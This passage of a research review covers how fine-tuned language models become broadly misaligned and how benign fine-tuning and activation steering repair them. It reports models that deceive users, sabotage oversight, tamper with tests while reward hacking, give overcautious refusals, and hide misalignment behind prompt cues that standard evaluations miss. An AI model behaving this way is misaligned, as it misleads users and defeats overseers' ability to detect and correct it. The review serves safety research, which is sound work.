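The 0.1% score covers only the 44 questions, none of which asks for code, so it would miss any misalignment that returns under coding prompts. Wang and colleagues also used a wider set of 179 prompts to test for insecure code, invented facts, attempts to avoid oversight and other faults. Every measure improved during retraining on secure code, but some took much longer than 35 steps, and some had not fully returned to baseline after 180 steps (720 examples).

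That baseline was a model fine-tuned on secure code from the start, not the original GPT-4o. The team chose it because any fine-tuning, on good or bad data, made some measures worse, including how often the model invented facts. A repaired model could therefore match the baseline and still invent facts more often than the original GPT-4o.

### Why the source of the good answers matters

Health advice can repair a model damaged by insecure code, even though it contains no examples of secure programming. The likely explanation involves the "toxic persona" latent. When Wang and colleagues added this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every advice subject and worse at predicting nearly all the datasets of correct answers.

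Training on bad answers about almost any subject should therefore push the model towards the toxic persona, and training on good answers should push it back. The team made this measurement on the original model, so it is only indirect evidence about the misaligned one, but it is consistent with the speed of the health-advice run.

Each secure code example pairs the kind of request found in the insecure data with the opposite kind of answer, so it directly lowers the probability of writing a vulnerability. Health advice presumably affects insecure coding only through whatever the two behaviours share inside the model. That would explain why the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and why Wang and colleagues suspect that the health advice mainly suppressed the broader effects.

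The activations support this interpretation. Retraining on health advice reduced the activity of the toxic persona latent but did not bring it back to its original level, even though the misalignment score had fallen to 0.5%.

A more active latent may be a warning sign even when the misalignment score is near zero. When the team mixed good and bad examples in the original fine-tune, the latent became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, for both code and health advice, while the misalignment score stayed at or near zero. The score reached 5.8% when 25% of the health advice was wrong and 0.7% when 75% of the code was insecure. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but the latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, and the model deceived users and sabotaged oversight more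 often. A developer who repairs a model with data from another domain therefore has reason to check more than the misalignment score.

### When harmless data makes a model worse

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more misaligned. OpenAI trained an internal "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o to answer every request. Before further fine-tuning, this model had a misalignment score of 7%, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their lives. Fine-tuning on harmless answers written by humans made the model worse, mostly because it gave more of the same kinds of misaligned answers. Across these runs and others that used examples of cheating, the score rose to as much as three times its original level. Fine-tuning on correct answers written by GPT-4o reduced the score or left it about the same.

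Training on human-written data also made the ordinary GPT-4o slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. One such model, trained on harmless Python functions, suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to keep a neighbour away. Wang and colleagues think this effect differs from emergent misalignment, because these datasets barely activated the toxic persona latent and harmless data had nearly as large an effect as bad data.

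They suspect that the cause is training on text unlike the model's own. To test this, they had GPT-4o make minimal, often barely noticeable edits to several human-written datasets. For a set of C# functions, the edits reduced incoherence after fine-tuning from 8.1% to 3.3% and misalignment from 2.0% to 0.5%. Both successful repairs used answers GPT-4o had written. The team did not try to repair the insecure-code model with human-written answers, but these results suggest this might have worked less well. Someone preparing data for a repair could have the original model write the answers and then check them.

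Wang and colleagues show that light fine-tuning can fix this specific type of misalignment, but they do not claim that it would fix every type. The insecure-code model became misaligned through a single short fine-tune on one narrow dataset, whereas the helpful-only model's faults came from a broader training process and were amplified by some harmless data.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find directions for steering, the team compared models before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They trained their sparse autoencoder on activations recorded while GPT-4o's base model, which had only been pretrained, processed about 136 billion tokens of text. The autoencoder uses at most 64 of its 2.1 million latents for each activation vector.

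The researchers ran the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned models on the 44 questions. One of the nine was trained on insecure code and the others on obviously wrong advice in the eight subjects. The researchers averaged each latent's activity over all the tokens, subtracted the original model's average from the misaligned models' average, and ranked the latents by the increase. They kept the top 1,000 for the next stage.

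A latent whose activity rises after bad training does not necessarily cause bad behaviour, so the team then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. They added the latent's direction at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, and kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. Because some latents need stronger steering than others, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 for each of the 40 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents that affected misalignment most.

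The toxic persona ranked only tenth by increase in activity, but steering with it had the strongest effect, making 57% of the original GPT-4o's answers misaligned. The next two strongest, which respond to sarcastic bad advice and to satire, reached 43% and 38%. Six of the ten relate to sarcasm, mockery or understatement, so the misaligned character is often more like a cynical joker than a villain.

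The ten directions are related but distinct. The cosine similarity between the toxic persona and each of the others is at most 0.20, and the highest between any two of the ten is 0.34. They also produce different faults. Steering with the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests but caused no factual errors, while the satire latent caused factual errors in 22%. The model trained on subtly wrong health advice recommended illegal acts in 84% and made factual errors in 83%. No single latent reproduced all the faults of any fine-tuned model, which gives some reason to doubt that removing one direction would repair them all.

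The search required questions that bring out the misbehaviour. The team tested whether the first stage could work without these questions by comparing latent activity on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. A developer reading through the top 100 would therefore have found all four, but would still need a behavioural test to learn which of the 100 mattered.

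### Steering the misaligned models

To repair the misaligned models, Wang and colleagues subtracted the toxic persona direction, again choosing the strongest setting that kept incoherence at or below 10%. According to OpenAI, this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the model trained on bad legal advice.

Steering and benign fine-tuning both nearly eliminated the measured misalignment in the insecure-code model. Fine-tuning was much easier because it required 140 good answers and no knowledge of the model's internals, whereas steering required an autoencoder trained on billions of tokens and a search through 1,000 candidates. The 10% limit on incoherence is also fairly loose, since few developers would accept a model that gives a garbled or irrelevant answer to one question in ten. OpenAI acknowledges that adding a single vector can feel like a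 "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that full fine-tuning can make.

These experiments all used steering. Wang and colleagues did not project the directions out, so they provide only indirect evidence about ablation.

### Putting the assistant back

Steering worked much better when the researchers added latents that the bad training had weakened. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same models and autoencoder to examine the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. He steered the misaligned models towards each one at a strength of 0.4. Many of the most effective latents respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

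The latent whose activity had fallen the most worked best. Adding it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. Every other latent that reduced misalignment increased incoherence. This latent is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the text that activates it most is instructional and explanatory, so Dupré la Tour named it the "assistant persona".

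Removing these latents from the original GPT-4o often did little to misalign it. Adding the toxic persona latent did misalign it, and removing that latent from the fine-tuned model reduced the misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona latents cause the bad behaviour and that the assistant latents protect against it.

If this is right, ablation is limited as a repair because it can set an unwanted component to zero but cannot restore one that bad training has reduced. Steering can do both, since it can add a direction as well as subtract one, and so can benign fine-tuning. Ablating the toxic persona might still be enough for a mild case.

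Steering towards the assistant persona made answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away from it made them creative and whimsical. Constant steering towards this persona might therefore make a model worse at fiction or role play.

### Four open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat these steering experiments on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues ran similar experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model with rank-32 LoRA on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, which made 17 to 35% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmless answers from the same domains made at most 0.4% misaligned.

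Their search differed from OpenAI's in two ways. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, instead of with the original model, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. They also chose candidates by reading descriptions of what activates each latent, which they call a feature, and looking for themes such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), sarcasm and manipulation. Of the 126 selected features, 25 caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than the bad fine-tuning had. As in GPT-4o, the size of a feature's increase did not predict how well it would work for steering.

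Vetter and colleagues subtracted these features one at a time to repair the misaligned models. The table gives one of the most effective features for each model, at the strength that worked best.

| Model | Feature subtracted | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 22.9% → 2.9% | 23.8% → 2.1% | 27.1% → 8.3% |
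| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonisation | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 25.4% → 4.2% | 21.3% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 11.7% |

(Elsewhere in the study, the starting rate for Qwen's medical model is 20.7%.)

Only Gemma 2 returned to about the level of a harmlessly fine-tuned model in all three domains. The other models improved a great deal, but generally less in the security domain. Llama's security model also became less coherent, as its share of incoherent answers rose from 17.9% before steering to 22.9% after.

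How strongly a feature caused misalignment poorly predicted how well subtracting it would repair a misaligned model. Two Gemma 2 features each made about 35% of answers misaligned when the researchers added them to a well-behaved model. Subtracting the megalomaniacal declarations feature nearly eliminated misalignment, but subtracting the other, which responds to moralising about gender roles, left 9.6 to 14.6% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar mismatch when they ablated a direction that could cause misalignment in other models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever is causing that model's misalignment, so a developer has to test candidate features on the model that needs repair.

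Adding back features that bad training had suppressed worked about as well as subtracting harmful ones, in line with OpenAI's result. In the medical models, adding back a feature for claiming to be an assistant reduced Llama's misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%, and adding back one for politely expressing uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.5% to 1.3%. In most cases the effect carried over to the other domains.

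The lowest rates probably understate misalignment somewhat. Each comes from 240 answers to eight questions, so 0.4% is a single misaligned answer, and the researchers picked the best result from many features and strengths using those same questions. They tested random features only for causing misalignment in well-behaved models, where these almost never had an effect. Subtracting a random feature from a misaligned model might also reduce its misalignment to some extent, just by disturbing what the bad fine-tuning had taught it.

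## What remains after benign training: misalignment that returns with the right prompt

Researchers rarely test a repaired model with questions that resemble the data that misaligned it. In OpenAI's 35-step repair of GPT-4o, for example, the main test questions never asked for code. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested apparently well-behaved models with prompts that do resemble the bad data. Very little misalignment returned in GPT-4o when benign fine-tuning had followed the bad training, but much more returned when the model had been trained on good and bad examples together.

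### Insecure code, then ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, then trained separate copies of the resulting models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The user prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers.

Each model answered Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions 100 times, with and without a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. This coding prompt contains no harmful instructions and only makes a question about, say, gender roles look more like the coding requests in the bad data.

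After training on 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions and did about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA. But with the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Little misalignment remains. Over three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400, and the rate on the standard questions, a tenth of that, is a single answer. The factor of ten is very uncertain, since one more misaligned answer to the standard questions would have halved it. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code is misaligned far more often, in about 20% of answers to plain questions and 65% of answers to questions that evoke coding. The coding cues in the two experiments may not have been identical, but benign fine-tuning evidently removed nearly all of the misalignment under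 both kinds of prompt.

Some misalignment also remained in other models. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions after 10,000 chat examples, but Dubiński and colleagues describe its misalignment under the coding prompt as "substantial". That doesn't necessarily mean a high overall rate, because they use the same word for GPT-4o, whose misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still misaligned under the coding prompt after about 43,000 chat examples. Replacing the Anthropic prompts with ones from Alpaca gave the same pattern.

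Placing the question inside a web application template, or adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also produced more misalignment than the plain question did.

Standard tests are likely to miss this remaining misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) covers three open models and pairs 12 kinds of bad data with 12 kinds of aligned repair data. After most of the repairs, misalignment on a broad set of questions was low, whether or not the repair data resembled the bad data. This is good evidence that benign fine-tuning works in general, but such questions mostly measure misalignment that appears without a cue.

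### Good and bad examples in one training run

Developers often mix datasets instead of training on them one after another, and bad examples may slip into a mostly good collection. Dubiński and colleagues tested a simple case of this with recipes. They generated 3,000 names of fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 of other dishes, with a recipe for each. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and the rest were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes in which 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes were dangerous.

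They then asked the eight standard questions in a plain version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of requests for a way to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of requests to choose historical guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain versions of these questions. None of the three requests was for a recipe, so the model's misalignment extended beyond poisoning fish, but it appeared only when the subject was fish or the sea.

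The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues state in their main text that plain questions drew no misaligned answers at any mix, but their appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several plain questions with only 10% poisonous recipes. These answers became more common as the share of poisonous recipes grew.

They also mixed insecure code with harmless chat, two very different kinds of data. The table compares GPT-4o trained on these mixes with GPT-4o trained on the two datasets one after the other.

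| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | about 20% | 65% |
| Mix with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

GPT-4.1 was more susceptible. With the coding prompt, 31.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on data that was 20% insecure code, and 43.3% after training on data that was 90% insecure code. On the standard questions, the rate never exceeded 2.1%.

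Diluting the bad data did little to reduce the hidden misalignment. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the coding prompt by less than three points, and models trained on just 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell as the share rose further. Extra training runs at three of the mixes confirmed that this pattern was not noise.

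These results may also explain why, in OpenAI's experiments with mixed data, a small amount of bad data made the toxic persona latent more active but left the misalignment score near zero. The models may have been misaligned only when a prompt contained a cue, and the test questions contained none.

The prompt that reveals misalignment can be an ordinary request that many users might make without thinking about security. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of bad security advice and chat, and the model looked aligned until they asked it to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

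A cue also makes the prompt longer. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, which studies mixed data in Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured misalignment. Length could therefore account for part of the coding prompt's effect. It is much less likely to explain the fish results, because the fish questions are only a few words longer than the plain ones.

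### How good examples teach a model when to behave

Mixed training rewards a model for behaving differently in different contexts. If a share p of the examples is insecure code and the rest is chat, training minimises

L = p·L_code + (1 − p)·L_chat

where L_code and L_chat are the average losses on the two kinds of example. A model that is malicious everywhere predicts the insecure code well but the harmless chat badly. A model that is malicious only when a prompt looks like a coding task can do well on both. The chat examples therefore teach the model to behave well in chat, while the insecure code continues to reward bad behaviour in coding.

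When the chat training comes second, L_code drops out, so training no longer rewards the insecure code. It doesn't directly penalise it either, because the chat examples contain no coding tasks. As with OpenAI's health-advice repair, the training can reduce bad behaviour in coding only through whatever the chat and coding contexts share. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that fine-tuning on bad data changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the usual remedies reduce the general changes without fully erasing the context-specific ones.

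The rates in the table fit this explanation when compared as odds, the number of misaligned answers for each other answer. In the model trained only on insecure code, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 without a coding cue and 65/35 = 1.86 with one, so the cue multiplies them by about 7. After later chat training, the cue multiplies the odds by about 10. In the mix with 90% insecure code, it multiplies them by at least 80. Later benign training seems to have reduced the odds of misalignment by roughly the same factor with and without the cue, while mixing made the model much more sensitive to the cue. The comparison is rough because one of the rates is based on about one answer.

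A model can learn such a condition without any benign examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models only on bad medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to answer between start and end tags. Afterwards, 12.2 to 22.8% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned when the prompt included that instruction, compared with 0.0 to 1.0% when it didn't. Adding benign medical examples to the training data hardly changed either figure.

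Saxena's conclusion that mixing plays no role in creating the boundary is too strong as a general claim. Good examples clearly helped to confine the misalignment in GPT-4o, where its rate on plain questions was about 20% after training on insecure code alone and below 0.4% when chat made up a tenth of the data. A consistent cue also does not always confine the behaviour, since 6 to 16% of answers in Saxena's own experiments with risky financial advice were misaligned even without the tags.

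Models can accidentally learn this kind of condition for many behaviours besides misalignment. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models pick up incidental features of a chunk as signals for when to apply that behaviour. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers traced several such faults in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public, to specific patterns in that data.

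### Safety training after reward hacking

Much more misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described models that had learned reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. The models learned this during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts at a task, and also became misaligned in other ways.

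MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on human preferences between answers to chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests. In agentic tests, where a model carries out tasks instead of just answering questions, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained.

The 70% figure comes from the worst of several tests and is a share of the earlier misalignment, not of all answers. It is still far higher than in GPT-4o, where less than 1% of the misalignment under coding cues remained. The two experiments differ in the bad behaviour, the training method and the tests, so it is unclear which difference matters most. One plausible reason for the gap is that chat examples have less influence on long tasks than on short questions with an unusual format. A developer whose model will work as an agent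 should include agentic tasks in both the repair data and the tests.

### Adding the cue to the repair data

If some misalignment survives benign training because the good examples lack the cue, adding the cue to those examples should help remove it. The best test comes from models whose developers had changed the training prompts to make bad behaviour seem acceptable, which leaves a similar gap. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but Dubiński and colleagues raised the rate to 7.1% by adding a classroom setting to the questions. With the same change, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%.

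Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) warns that such interventions are easy to misjudge because they also change how much the training prompts differ from the test prompts.

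Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained three open models on harmful advice about extreme sports, using an inoculation prompt. The models gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt, but 28.9 to 40.4% of their answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was restored. To repair each model, the researchers recorded 200 of its answers without a system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions and trained the model to give the same answers.

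One pass through these examples reduced misalignment under the inoculation prompt by 96 to 100%. Training on 200 ordinary Alpaca examples reduced it only partly, so the improvement did not come from extra training alone. The repair also held for paraphrases and indirect versions of the inoculation prompt, which produced at most 3% misaligned answers. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice still responded to a blunt instruction to be malicious, although a model not trained on bad data might also follow such an instruction.

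This approach works only if the developer knows the cue. With inoculation prompting, the developer knows the cue because they wrote it. For a model made misaligned by training on insecure code, examples of secure code would supply much of the missing context. Dubiński and colleagues retrained their models only on general chat, so we don't know how a model retrained on secure code would respond to the coding prompt.

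Someone who doesn't know the cue has to search for it, and the wording of the training prompts is an imperfect guide. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried many system prompts on inoculated Qwen2.5 models. For each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token before the answer and the average activations for the bad training examples. Across prompts, the rank correlation between this similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model. The correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51 when they instead used a separate text model to measure how close each prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

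Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which probably makes their method look somewhat better than it is. The method also requires the bad training examples or the inoculation prompt for comparison, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

SURF, a tool from Murray and colleagues, searches for prompts that bring out a fault the user has described, without needing the tested model's training data or weights. One model writes test prompts that combine features such as a subject, a language or a format. A second model scores the tested model's answers for the fault, and the next round favours the features that produced the worst answers. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using SURF to look for conditional misalignment, although Murray and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

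### Ablation and the coding prompt

Dubiński and colleagues did not test directional ablation, so their results can't show whether it would leave less conditional misalignment than benign fine-tuning. It might, because ablation during generation applies to every prompt and doesn't depend on having good examples for each context. Kwon and colleagues also found that the prompts most likely to bring misalignment back put the model in a state similar to its state during the bad training. If the misalignment uses the same direction in both cases, removing that direction could block it under cues the developer never thought of. But Kwon and colleagues' evidence is only correlational, and a direction estimated from answers to plain questions may miss part of what a coding prompt activates.

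Estimating a direction from a model that benign training has already repaired would also be difficult. Drake and Eberstadt needed dozens of misaligned answers for each direction, while the repaired GPT-4o produced only about ten. A model trained on mixed data would be a better subject, because it gives many misaligned answers under the coding prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 has public weights and shows the same effect, so researchers could extract a direction from its answers under one coding cue, ablate it, and test the model again under the others.

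## A vision-language model repaired both ways, and other tests of steering after training

OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o allow only a rough comparison of benign fine-tuning and steering. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tested both repairs on the same misaligned vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and scored them the same way. Benign fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than steering did, but both left much of it in place.

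### Two repairs of one model

Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using rank-128 LoRA on 1,500 examples. Each example paired a photograph of a face with a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer. In one, the question was whether a Black teenager was already involved in street crime, and the stereotyped answer was that gangs had recruited him before he was 12.

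They then asked the model 250 questions about everyday photographs, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 (aligned) to 100. The average score was 1.37 before the fine-tuning and 70.71 after it. On 150 questions without images, the fine-tuned model scored only 41.19. With a rank-8 adapter the gap was even wider, 39.12 with images and 1.19 without, so a developer who tested that model only on text would have thought it harmless. (Gulati and Raval also give exactly 39.12 for a rank-128 model trained on 10% bad data, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error.)

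For the benign repair, the researchers assumed that the developer doesn't know what the bad data was about. They trained the misaligned model on about 2,000 examples labelled safe from an unrelated domain of the safety dataset BeaverTails-V.

For steering, they ran the misaligned and original models on the same prompts and averaged the difference between their activations at one layer:

c = average over prompts x of (h_bad(x) − h_orig(x))

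While the misaligned model generated its answers, they subtracted αc from the residual stream. With α = 1, this cancels the average shift that the bad fine-tuning caused at that layer. As a check, they also added the vector. Adding it at half its length at layer 20 raised the score to 79.17.

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.37 |
| After bad fine-tuning | 70.71 |
| Benign fine-tuning | 40.79 |
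| Steering at layer 20, α = 1.1 | 55.34 |
| Steering at layer 20, α = 1.7 | 50.36 |
| Steering at the second layer, α = 1.1 | 55.32 |
| Steering at the second layer, α = 1.7 | 69.09 |

The second layer is 25 in their results but 32 in their description of the method.

### How far to trust the scores

The ranking is fairly convincing for this one model. Steering finished almost ten points behind even though Gulati and Raval picked the best of six settings using the test questions, and even though the steering vector required the original model, which the benign repair did not. However, they tried only two layers and three positive strengths, and at layer 20 the score was still falling at the highest strength, so a finer search might have closed some of the gap. They also subtracted a vector instead of projecting it out, so the result is weak evidence about ablation.

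The scores are harder to interpret because the judge was instructed to count misdescribing the image as misalignment and to choose the higher range when in doubt. One answer from the misaligned model, which described a skydiving scene unrelated to the photograph, scored 95. Steering too hard can also make a model misdescribe an image, so the rebound to 69.09 may reflect broken answers more than prejudiced ones. Gulati and Raval suspect a loss of coherence too, but did not score coherence separately.

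Each score is also an average, across the questions, of the worst of three answers. A model that gave a terrible answer one time in five would have about a 49% chance of giving at least one in three attempts (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49), so this measure makes occasional misbehaviour look frequent. Averaging the three answers instead lowers the unrepaired model's score from 70.71 to 55.23. Gulati and Raval don't give that average for the repaired models, and it may be considerably lower than their worst-of-three scores of 40.79 and 50.36.

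Even so, the benign repair looks weak compared with OpenAI's, in which about 140 examples nearly eliminated GPT-4o's measured misalignment. Part of the difference is that OpenAI counted only clearly evil answers, while Gulati and Raval average a graded score. The data may also matter, because GPT-4o wrote OpenAI's good answers, whereas Gemma probably did not write those in BeaverTails-V. Since BeaverTails-V is a safety dataset, Gulati and Raval's result may not hold for ordinary harmless data such as image captions.

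Answer length can also distort such results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in response length explained most of the effect. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could again make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. A fair test of benign fine-tuning should therefore use good and bad answers of similar length.

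### Subtracting a direction in four small models

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tested steering on four model families, with better controls. Syed fine-tuned each model on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, then counted how many answers to 115 prompts showed "code spillover", meaning that they contained code or references to insecure programming. The steering direction was the difference in mean activation between the fine-tuned and original models at the last layer and the last prompt token.

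| Model | Answers with spillover, of 115 | After subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

Each model gave four such answers before fine-tuning. Syed describes the reductions as 21 to 51 points, but these are counts of answers, equal to 18 to 44 percentage points.

Spillover is a poor measure of misalignment, because it counts harmless code and misses harmful advice in prose. Syed also calls the prompts non-coding, although the appendix lists 15 of them as coding prompts. The experiment is better evidence about a narrow habit spreading to other answers than about misalignment.

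So much spillover may have remained because Syed steered the activations only at the last prompt token and only at the last layer. No later layer or token uses that vector, so the change should directly affect only the first token of the answer. It still removed 43 to 69% of the spillover, which suggests that the choice between code and prose often depends on how an answer starts. But a model that starts in prose can still drift into code.

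In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the effect clearly depended on the direction, because random directions of the same length, and directions at right angles to the real one, changed the count by at most 2 of 115. The result for Gemma was less certain, since one of four random directions reduced the count by at least half as much as the real one.

Directions translated from one model to another failed this test. Syed translated them using a linear map learned between the activations of each pair of models. Six of the 12 translated directions reduced spillover substantially, by 13 to 46 answers, but in all six cases at least one control direction did at least half as well. Random directions barely worked in Llama when matched to Llama's own direction, but they worked when matched to a direction translated from Qwen. This is probably because the translated vectors were longer, and almost any push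 of that size disrupted the model's habit of writing code. It is therefore better to estimate the direction in the model that needs repair.

### Steering a misaligned Llama towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, repaired a misaligned model with a direction they had found before it became misaligned. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, with system prompts telling it either to admit the mistake or to hide it. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to get an honesty direction v and a threshold m between honest and dishonest answers.

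Their two methods change only the tokens that fall on the dishonest side of the threshold. If a token's component along v is ρ, and ρ is below m, they apply one of these:

Target method: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The target method sets every such token's component to the same value, s, whereas ablation would set it to zero. The mirror method moves a token further the more dishonest it looks. With α = 1 it is an exact reflection, but Herbster and colleagues chose α = 4, which puts a token seven times as far above the threshold as it was below. Their target s was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers.

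They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The target method reduced this share to 24.2% and the mirror method to 20.8%. The average alignment score rose from 45.2 to only about 61, compared with 98.7 for the original model.

Honesty recovered completely. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the bad fine-tuning had lowered the honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The steering therefore worked as intended, and some misalignment probably remained because dishonesty was only part of the problem, since a model can sincerely recommend a reckless investment.

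Steering for honesty also reduced the model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 82.2 to 78.9 with the mirror method and to 65.8 with the target method. Herbster and colleagues found that many tokens of ordinary text lie below the honesty threshold, so the target method moved them far from their usual values. The mirror method barely moves tokens just below the threshold and also left less misalignment, so it is the better choice here. Neither method measurably slowed the model.

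### Why some misalignment remains

A fixed vector can cancel only the average effect of bad fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning shifts the activations for prompt x by c + e(x), where c is the average shift and e(x) is specific to the prompt. Subtracting αc from the misaligned model's activations leaves

h_orig(x) + (1 − α)c + e(x)

No value of α affects the prompt-specific shift e(x). A LoRA adapter can easily produce such shifts because its output BAh depends on the input h. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering amounts to changing only a layer's constant term.

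Gulati and Raval's scores fit this account. At α = 1.1, steering slightly more than cancelled the average shift, but the misalignment score was still 55. Much of the misalignment probably came from prompt-specific shifts or from changes to later layers. At α = 1.7, the activations were on average further from the original model's than at α = 1.1, so the extra improvement at layer 20 came from pushing them past the original model's.

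Projection does adapt to each token, but a behaviour can persist if it also depends on other directions. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied Llama-3.3-70B's habit of answering certain requests with a clarifying question. Projecting out one direction at all 80 layers reduced such replies from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23 such replies. This habit did not come from bad fine-tuning, but the result shows that one direction can account for most, but not all, of a behaviour.

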